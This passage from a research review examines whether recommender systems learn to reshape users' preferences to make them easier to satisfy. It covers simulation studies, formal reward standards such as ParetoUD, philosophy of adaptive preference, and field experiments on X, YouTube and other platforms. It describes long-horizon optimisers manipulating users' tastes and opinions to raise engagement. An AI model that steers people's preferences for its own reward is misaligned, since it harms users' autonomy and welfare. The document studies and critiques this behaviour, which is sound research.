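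The rule for how users change comes from a theory of chosen preferences that the economist Douglas Bernheim and others published in 2021. After each step, users choose the tastes they will have at the next one. They consider how much they would enjoy the feed they expect if they had the new tastes, and how good that outcome would be by their current tastes, which get nine-tenths of the weight. They expect the next feed to resemble whatever was most common in the last one. Someone who has just seen a lot of cookery videos therefore expects more of them, and drifts towards liking cookery because that would make the next feed more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues call such tastes "convenient".

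Users also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to its share of the feed multiplied by

$$e^{\beta \times \text{value}},$$

so a high β means that the user nearly always picks something they like. β has one peak of 4 at 270° on the circle and a lower peak of 1 at 80°. Given an even mix of everything, a user at 80° would average an engagement of about 0.45 per item, and a user at 270° would average about 0.86. All users start near 130°, so the less rewarding peak is closer to them.

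Carroll and colleagues designed these peaks to show the incentive to make users more predictable. A user who moves to 270° also becomes easier to satisfy.

### Scoring a feed by other versions of its users

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender, with a discount factor of 0, and a long-horizon one, with a discount factor of 0.99. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one had a similar but much weaker effect. When users saw random recommendations, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak.

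They then trained a second pair of recommenders with a penalty for changing users. Each of these tried to maximise the sum of three scores, which value the same chosen items by the user's current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives average totals for all four recommenders:

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
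|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, but the items users chose were worth nothing overall when judged by their initial tastes. The later choices probably cancelled out the value of the earlier ones, since an item at 270° is worth cos 140°, or about −0.77, to somebody whose tastes are still at 130°.

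The penalty lowers the long-horizon system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of nearly 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, and it puts engagement below even the ordinary myopic system's. A company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalty.

The penalised system's high total is weak evidence that the penalty works, because the system was trained to raise that total. Plots of users' tastes are better evidence. They show that tastes stayed closer to where they began and to where random recommendations would have taken them. The scores also point to a drawback. On average, the recommended items suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

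### Natural preference shifts

Since people's tastes change anyway, Carroll and colleagues wanted to compare a system's effects with how people would have changed without it. Ideally, they say, we would observe users who could see and take in everything on the platform and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such users exist, so Carroll and colleagues use a feed of randomly chosen items instead. Nothing the user does affects what this feed shows, so no policy is steering them, though it isn't the same as seeing everything. They call the changes that happen under this feed *natural preference shifts*.

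They treat these shifts as safe, but not necessarily good. If a recommender moves people's preferences in a very different direction, that is a reason to investigate, though the change may be harmless. The penalty will therefore sometimes count against changes that users would welcome.

The effects of a random feed are still not quite "natural". Random recommendations draw users towards 80°, so they aren't neutral here, just as they weren't in Jiang and colleagues' model. And a person without a recommender would search for things, ask friends and subscribe to favourite authors, none of which resembles a random feed.

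The penalty measures how much better the chosen items suit the user's actual tastes than they suit the tastes the user would otherwise have had, not how far the user's tastes have moved. A system could therefore change someone's tastes a good deal and incur little penalty, provided that the chosen items suited both sets of tastes.

### Forecasting the shifts before launch

Real platforms can't directly observe users' tastes, or the tastes users would have had otherwise. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether a neural network could infer them from past feeds and choices, then simulate how users would change under an unreleased recommender. They gave it 7,500 simulated sessions of ten steps each. They also had to supply a rule for how tastes lead to choices, because erratic clicks could otherwise come from either weak or changing tastes. With that rule, the network predicted users'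 next tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

The network was less reliable about the manipulative system. It estimated a total of 8.91 for the ordinary long-horizon recommender, whose true total was 6.33, and 14.87 for the penalised one, whose true total was 16.05. It ranked the two correctly but underestimated the gap between them, at 6 points instead of 9.7. Half of its data came from a recommender that showed an even mix of items 80% of the time, which must have made the effects of a random feed easier to learn. Most companies probably have far less data of that kind.

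Earlier recommenders may already have shaped existing users' tastes. To deal with this, Carroll and colleagues built a version that estimates a user's initial tastes from later choices and then replays the user's history under a different recommender, but its predictions were somewhat worse.

Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property. The difference between 7.49 and 5.71 is therefore not an estimate of what a platform could gain by changing people. The simulated users also have to pick something from every feed, so they can't stop using the platform. The experiment supports a narrower claim about measurement, that comparing a manipulative recommender with a baseline can expose the manipulation even when its engagement looks excellent.

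### Bob before and after

The 2022 method gives equal weight to three versions of the user without saying why those three should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, took up that question directly. The usual model of reinforcement learning has a single reward function. Theirs, the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, has a whole family of reward functions, written

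$$R_\theta(s, a, s').$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the system's action and *s′* is the state that follows. θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning everything in them that affects how they rate events, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the world and θ. A person in one cognitive state can also rate events that happen while they are in another. For example, I can say today how I would feel about a future in which someone has manipulated me into being happy.

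Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system stops, he goes back to normal. The two Bobs rate the system's choices as follows:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose this goes on for ten rounds, and Bob's preferences at the time determine each round's score. Leaving him alone scores 100. Showing him conspiracies scores 800, with −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine. But ordinary Bob would rate all ten rounds of conspiracies at −1,000, and the conspiracy theorist would rate them at 1,000. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

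As in the earlier example of the user with two topics, the best policy depends on the horizon. Over two rounds the system earns 20 points by leaving Bob alone and 0 by converting him, but over three rounds it earns 30 by leaving him alone and 100 by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the person changes than it ever could without the change, then every optimal policy will influence the person when the horizon is long enough.

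Shortening the horizon doesn't prevent every kind of unwanted influence. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces users' trust in the platform later, so a system with a short horizon will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short horizon does prevent a system from learning any influence that takes many steps, but this also rules out good influence, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

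### Eight standards for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a designer might give such a system:

| Standard | Whose ratings count | What happens to ordinary Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converted |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone |
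| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the present step only | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Left alone |

Real-time reward gives a system an incentive to turn people into higher scorers, even though it seems to respect them by letting them rate each moment as they live through it. A recommender maximises this reward when it adds up clicks over a long horizon, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's user tampering is an example of the result. Final reward is even more permissive, though it appeals to the idea that people judge best in hindsight. Under final reward, the system would convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if there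 were only one round, because the converted Bob does the rating.

The next idea is to go by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects ordinary Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, the system will work to keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, since the system may be the reason he still gives the same answer.

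Optimising for initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates it and rates every further day at −10. The best policy according to Derek's original ambition is still to make him a poet and keep him one indefinitely, however miserable he becomes.

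The "natural shifts" reward, the standard closest to the 2022 method, avoids some of the lock-in by letting a person's tastes develop. It fails in Derek's case because he would have gone on longing to be a poet without the assistant, so the system still makes him one. It also rules out helping people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

Under constrained real-time reward, the system may satisfy the preferences people have at each moment, but those preferences must develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing. This is a severe restriction on a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

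Myopic reward permits any influence that raises reward immediately, such as clickbait, and makes systems less capable. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person to satisfy, but that choice is the hard part. Even a good choice can go wrong, because satisfying Derek's ambitious self turns him into someone who no longer has the ambition.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system act only if every version of the person that could come about rates the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. Suppose the system could show Bob a cookery video that wouldn't change his beliefs. Ordinary Bob rates this at 20 and the conspiracy theorist rates it at −50. The video passes because they rate doing nothing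 at 10 and −100 respectively. Influencing the person can also pass, if every version agrees that it is an improvement.

Any one version has a veto, which is a problem because the conspiracy theorist can block a change that ordinary Bob would welcome, and vice versa. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the standard would often recommend inaction in practice, and so makes alignment trivial. This is a fair worry about practice, but the standard itself doesn't always favour inaction. Doing nothing always passes the first test, because the test compares it with itself, but it fails the second whenever another permitted policy is better for one version and worse for none.

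### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will object. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings as Bob.

Many people will think that the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No standard based only on the numbers can produce both results. A system that maximises real-time reward would nudge Diana but also radicalise Bob, while one that maximises initial reward would leave both of them alone. A designer could write a separate rule for each case, but a social media feed raises too many cases, about hobbies, travel, politics and much else, for anyone to settle in advance.

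One could object that the cases differ in ways the numbers don't capture, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant. They also made their task easier by assuming that the system knows every version of the person and how each action changes them. This leads them to the stronger conclusion that the problem would remain even if we knew people's preferences perfectly.

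They are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. People help friends and children whose preferences are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of what would be optimal. An AI system might be able to do the same. It would still need some idea of what makes a change acceptable, which people were debating long before recommender systems existed.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, introduced the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that has adjusted to what is available. He used it to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Elster argues that, on their view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them,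 so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book points out that the fox in the fable is simply wrong about the grapes. A better example would be a fox who had stopped wanting them. He would be making no mistake, and he would have everything he wanted. Holton finds two objections in Elster to counting this as a success:

- If people's wants adapt completely, then any policy will satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy wants gives no guidance.
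- The fox would still have been better off with the grapes.

The first objection applies directly to a feed. If a company can bring its users to like whatever it shows them, their satisfaction is no reason to prefer one feed over another. The second is harder to apply, because it requires a standard for what was good for the user other than what the user ended up wanting.

Elster doesn't condemn all adaptation. Stoics and Buddhists who train themselves to want only what they can have are deliberately planning their own characters, whereas the fox's wants change through a blind causal process he isn't aware of. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users fall in between. They choose convenient tastes, as a Stoic might, but they do so because of what the recommender has led them to expect from future feeds.

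The fox's situation also differs from that of a recommender's users in who benefits. Nobody put the grapes out of reach to make the fox despise them, and nobody benefits from its contempt. A recommender controls which options users see and scores higher when they adapt to those options. This is a reason to be suspicious of the change in their preferences, but not to reject every preference that came from outside. As the economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith, people learn most of their tastes from others.

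### Asking people which changes they want

The difference between the Stoic and the fox suggests consulting people's preferences about their own preferences, as Russell also proposed. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) divide these into two kinds. A *meta-preference* concerns which preferences a person has, as when someone with racist instincts wishes they didn't have them. A *preference-change preference* concerns how preferences form, which Russell wanted machines to learn about.

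Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to the 2022 method. They call its reasoning promising but its execution lacking, because it defines natural shifts as those that occur under a random feed. Their main objection, which would hold for any baseline, is that some users like the way a recommender changes them, and no causal analysis of what the recommender did can show which users these are. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a feed of mushroom recipes made him like them, the change would be unnatural by Carroll and colleagues' measure, but he would welcome it.

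Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could first ask whether they were comfortable with that, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about content. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts might supply the prediction. A system could also show people the tastes it has inferred. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, the user could tell it that this was an anomaly.

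Ashton and Franklin don't know how easily a recommender could get round this safeguard by first changing the meta-preferences, but meta-preferences seem more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change even that wish.

A second difficulty is that asking beforehand lets the earlier self decide. Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist, as we want, but if he already were one, he would refuse to change back. A tired Diana might also refuse the trainer. Requiring consent would then lock in existing preferences, the same problem Carroll and colleagues found with initial reward. Asking afterwards is no better, because Bob is probably glad of the change once he has been converted.

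Diana's case might be easier if, even when tired, she wished she were the kind of person who exercised. But Franklin and colleagues warn against assuming that a reflective wish like this, or meta-preference, should always be followed. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

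Researchers also disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some think the influence has to be hidden from the person. Ashton and Franklin think someone can be manipulated while knowing exactly what is happening. They describe manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing a person's preferences, without permission, in a way that reduces the person's autonomy. The word "deliberate" is a problem when the outsider is software, because people have as much reason to object to a change that nobody planned. Another test, which Franklin and colleagues take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. This test has the advantage of not requiring intent.

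Others have tried to decide which changes an AI system should follow once they have happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate shifts in people's moral judgements. If someone's later decisions reflect a better-formed view, a system should follow them. If the person has merely stopped considering all the information, it may be better to keep to their earlier decisions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a more ambitious proposal by Kanwal and Tran, who want researchers to treat the long-term formation of people's values as the central problem of AI alignment.

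### Discovering a preference through a feed

A recommender can change people in ways they could not have asked for. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, argues that recommenders can both help people be their authentic selves and get in the way.

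The harm comes from relying on behaviour. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown holds that people are authentic when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Clicks and viewing times reveal little about those desires. If someone skips one video and lets another play for twelve seconds, they may have enjoyed the second, hated it, or thought it a waste of time but struggled to look away. They may not have watched it at all, because their spouse was talking to them. The system will probably show them similar videos in every case.

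Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song as evidence that people often use their phones more than they would choose to. Participants could set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. This shows a conflict between what people do and what they would choose in advance, but not that an app created the conflict by changing their preferences.

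But recommendations can also help people understand themselves, as they did for House. Her account suggests that the feeds at least partly revealed her preferences rather than changing them. A random feed would have been less likely to prompt the discovery, so a penalty for departing from natural preference shifts could discourage this kind of help. It would also have been hard to ask for her consent, because asking whether she wanted to find out that she was bisexual would have told her that she was.

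People can also draw the wrong conclusion from what a recommender shows them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, whose feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah wrongly infers that she must behave like a conservative and starts to see less of her relatives. Brown therefore wants users to be told what "similar" means when a recommender groups them with "similar" users, though the technology for explaining the most complex recommenders doesn't yet exist.

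Brown also wants users to have more control, such as by choosing between ranking systems or telling a chatbot what they would like to see. This partly conflicts with the hope of self-discovery. If House had specified all her playlists, she might never have found the one that made her think. Brown proposes building discovery into the controls, so that a system might tell someone that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether they would like more. This is a sensible compromise, but many users ignore the controls they already have.

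### Is satisfying preferences the right aim?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, attack the assumption that a recommender does people good by giving them what they prefer. Nearly everyone in this debate assumes this and argues about which preferences to use. They argue that researchers justify recommenders by claiming that these systems estimate users' preferences and thereby serve their welfare, and that this justification is "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and relies on old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

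The criticism also applies to the proposed remedies. If users' choices are poor evidence of what is good for them, scoring a feed by their initial tastes, or by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, replaces one doubtful measure of welfare with another. Carroll and colleagues partly concede this in the 2022 paper, where they say that by "preferences" they mean only a hidden variable behind people's behaviour at a given moment, which doesn't capture their long-term preferences.

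The comparison is still useful despite this criticism. Suppose a system has given its users tastes they would not otherwise have had, and their earlier selves would have rated the result near zero. The company can see that this needs explaining without a complete theory of welfare, just as a doctor can investigate sudden weight loss without knowing the patient's ideal weight. But the company would find it hard to decide whether to reverse the change without a theory of welfare, or at least a judgement about welfare.

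## What field experiments on real platforms show

To confirm that a recommender on a real platform reshapes people to make them easier to satisfy, a study has to answer three questions:

1. Did the recommender change what people want, and not only what they saw or clicked?
2. Did the change make them easier to predict or satisfy?
3. Did it happen because the system's objective rewarded it?

Most field experiments measure at most what people want, and some measure only what they do. In 2020, for example, David Holtz and colleagues published an experiment on Spotify in which some listeners received podcast recommendations based on their taste in music, while others received whatever was popular in their demographic group. Personalised recommendations raised podcast streaming by about 29% and made each person's podcast listening about 12% less diverse. The drop in diversity doesn't show that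 listeners' tastes had narrowed, because they may always have liked one kind of podcast best and only now found enough of it.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. But in surveys over the following three months, the researchers detected no effect on the users' political attitudes or polarisation. Showing Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect either.

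Switching an algorithm off tests whether its effects wear off, not whether it had any. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid active US users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

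Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made opinions about policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It also made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on opinions. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

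Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off, so switching it off doesn't fully reverse the effect of switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, which is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to what they see.

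This is good evidence that a deployed recommender changed what some people think, but much weaker evidence that they became easier to satisfy. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned on, but the posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes as the chronological ones, so people may have used X more because the posts were more engaging. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm's objective rewarded the change in opinion. X's owner may have preferred the posts that changed opinions, or the algorithm may have picked them for immediate clicks and shifted opinions as a side effect.

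A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because it depends on whom people already follow. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, used a baseline closer to Carroll and colleagues' random feed. A video platform in India with about 200 million users replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million of them and left it unchanged for a comparison group of 6 million. Over a month, the random feed cut time spent on the platform by 35% and views of "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority, by 27%. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw about half as many, while those who had seen the fewest saw 13 in the month instead of 10.

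People's tastes don't seem to have changed to match their new feeds. Users shared fewer toxic posts overall, but they were 18% more likely to share each one they saw, which Kalra takes as a sign that they were seeking out what they already liked. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' behaviour is largely "immalleable".

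If real users came to like whatever they saw as quickly as the ones on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, a month of random posts should have changed their tastes noticeably, so the result is evidence against fast drift. It is weaker evidence against slow drift, because the personalised feed had already had time to influence these users, and tastes formed over years might take more than a month to fade. Kalra's estimate that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16% adds little, because it comes from a model that assumes users' preferences are fixed.

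### Changing what a feed contains

Researchers who can't retrain X's algorithm can still rearrange its output before a user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this with a browser extension used by 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence. For a week after three days of normal use, the extension either moved these posts down people's feeds or added more of them.

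On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than people with an unaltered feed, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings took about three years to change by that much. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The extra anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling no longer showed up in that survey.

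The experiment also provides rare evidence on whether hostile users are worth more to a platform. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reposted. Hostile political posts didn't get more engagement than moderate political ones. A larger study might have found a small gain, and a week leaves little time for one to appear. But if making people more partisan made them more profitable quickly, we would expect some sign of it here. We can't infer from the experiment what X's objective rewards, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

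In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a working imitation of YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage for an average of 23 minutes. In three of the experiments, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. A balanced list had two videos from each side of the debate, and a slanted list had three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other.

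Slanted lists changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos watched was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced lists, and among liberals it was 6 points higher. But someone picking videos at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the list offered more from one side, so these results give no sign that people's tastes changed.

Liu and colleagues found little change in attitudes. They could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most of their estimates were indistinguishable from zero. One exception was a shift of 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, in one experiment out of three. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme, and these also had no substantial effect on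 attitudes.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that 23 minutes is too short to show effects that build up over years. They add that the typical persuasion experiment they reviewed lasted under two minutes, and that such experiments often do find effects. A less obvious limitation, which matters more here, is that the slanted list followed a fixed rule and was not adjusted according to what changed each viewer. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing more of one side, but not what an optimiser could achieve by searching for whatever works.

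### Engagement without satisfaction

Researchers need to measure satisfaction to tell whether people have become easier to satisfy, and clicks measure it poorly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

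The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Users liked them only 0.06 standard deviations more overall, and liked the political ones 0.18 less. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer. More engagement can therefore go with less satisfaction, at least for political tweets.

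The audit compared two lists at one moment, so it can't show whether the algorithm had changed anybody. It also gives a reason for caution about the obvious remedy, ranking tweets by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because the new list had fewer tweets from the other political side.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far X's feed departs from the stated values of 715 American users. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's choices among those accounts' posts were slightly negatively correlated with users' values, at −0.15.

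Epstein and colleagues think replies are partly responsible. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who reply to object to a post may be shown more posts like it. The evidence for this loop is thin, because Epstein and colleagues haven't tested it experimentally and their analysis of what individual users engaged with rests on 961 actions by 149 people.

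### How far ahead platforms' systems look

None of these experiments examined how far ahead the software looks when it optimises for clicks. When Russell made his claim about social media in 2019, there was little public evidence that platforms used long-horizon systems, and Facebook's Horizon paper was mainly about notifications. Engineers at several companies have since published more evidence.

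YouTube is the clearest case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an early reinforcement learning method that engineers tested as one component of the recommender, not as a replacement for all of it. The method changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a later long-horizon system that YouTube fully launched, first on the page where people watch videos and then on the home page and Shorts. This system ranks videos by the user satisfaction expected to follow, giving less weight to later rewards, and counts what people do elsewhere on YouTube after they leave the current list.

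At least one very large platform has used software with the kind of objective that looked risky in the simulations. But two design features restrict what it could learn. It trains on what users did over the past few days, so it gets no credit for a change that takes months to raise its reward. It also assumes that future rewards depend on which video a user clicks, and not on the ones they saw and ignored. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender polarised its readers with articles they mostly didn't click on, and a system built on YouTube's assumption could not credit those articles with the later gain. YouTube's system could still learn that one video leads to more viewing than another, whether the video changes people's tastes or is the first part of a good series.

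According to Wu and colleagues, most other companies, including Meta and Pinterest, combined short-term predictions with a formula. They also put the Chinese video company Kuaishou in this group, but Kuaishou has experimented with longer horizons too. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system there that learns to increase the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that favours items people are likely to come back to within a week. *RecoMind*, the video-streaming test mentioned earlier, added up rewards within a session. Here are the gains from live tests:

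| System | What it tries to increase | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Wu and colleagues | Discounted future satisfaction | 0.21% at first launch, and 0.66% from a later improvement |
| Kuaishou short videos | Long-term value of viewer and creator pairs | 0.131% in watch time, 0.021% in weekly retention |
| Kwai live streams, also run by Kuaishou | The same | 38.64% in revenue |
| Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Return visits to items | About 0.1% in active users |
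| *RecoMind* | Rewards within a session | 15.81% in videos watched for at least ten seconds |

A gain of a tenth of a percent is worth a great deal of money on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, so engineers have good reason to keep looking for such gains. But these figures cover everything the new systems did better, including matching people with things they like. Any gain from changing people's preferences would be only part of the total.

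On Kwai, part of the revenue from live streams comes from gifts that viewers send to streamers. A system that aims to build up those relationships increases revenue whether it introduces people to streamers they were always going to like or fosters attachments they would otherwise never have formed, so higher revenue doesn't show which one happened.

### Two readings of the small effects

One reading is that the hypothesis is wrong about present systems. In Kalra's experiment, usage fell by a third when the platform stopped matching people with what they already liked, which shows how much it gains from matching alone. On YouTube and Kuaishou's short-video feed, looking further ahead added well under 1%, which fits what Freitas-Groff suspected in 2021. Piccardi and colleagues made people slightly more hostile and found no extra engagement. Even the shift in opinion on X can be explained by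 a system that promotes engaging posts and changes some readers by accident.

The other reading is that the studies were too short and lacked a suitable comparison group. Nearly all participants had already used recommenders for years. In its summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while political identity may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Recommenders also affect people who don't use them. As Milli and colleagues point out, creators learn to make what the algorithm rewards, and their posts also appear in chronological feeds. An experiment that changes the feed for one user at a time leaves this influence in place for every participant.

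Experiments that take people off a platform come somewhat closer to testing life without its recommender. In a 2018 experiment, Americans who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. But they also lost their friends' posts, their groups and about an hour of distraction, so we can't attribute the change to the feed's ranking.

The null results are strong evidence against the version of the claim in which an evening's or a month's recommendations radicalise ordinary users in large numbers, but weak evidence against slow changes in taste. Nearly all of these experiments measured political attitudes, which are among the hardest things to change about a person. A platform gains just as much when a user takes up cookery videos or becomes attached to a streamer, and hardly anyone has measured whether such tastes come from the recommender. This lack of evidence doesn't support the hypothesis,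 which has not yet been tested rigorously.

### An experiment that could settle it

A demanding test would start with new users, whose tastes the platform hasn't yet influenced, and would assign them at random to different feeds for at least a year. With their consent, the platform could compare four:

- A myopic feed.
- A long-horizon feed with the same reward and the same pool of items, which looks several months ahead.
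- A long-horizon feed that plans as if users' tastes will stay as they are, along the lines that Farquhar and colleagues proposed.
- A random feed.

To find out whether people's tastes had changed, researchers would need to show every group the same things. Every few weeks, each user could see items drawn at random from the whole catalogue and answer a survey outside the app about what they would like to watch. Users' behaviour in their own feeds wouldn't be enough, because the software also learns, and seems to have done so after the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo studied. Researchers could also give everyone a short sample of each subject before asking about it, to avoid mistaking a user's learning about gardening videos for coming to like them.

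Researchers could use the same test items to check whether people had become easier to predict or satisfy. To test predictability, they would train the same type of model on an equal number of responses from each group, then compare how accurately it predicted the remaining responses. To test ease of satisfaction, they could work out how much each user liked the best items in the catalogue.

The long-horizon feeds would show whether the objective was responsible. If tastes shifted further under the ordinary long-horizon feed than under the other three, and in directions that brought it more reward, it had probably learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. Its logs should then contain recommendations that reduced clicks at first but made up for the loss later. If the myopic feed shifted tastes just as much, the cause would be accidental drift. The feed that plans around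 fixed tastes would be the hardest to build, but we would learn a lot even from comparing myopic and long-horizon feeds.

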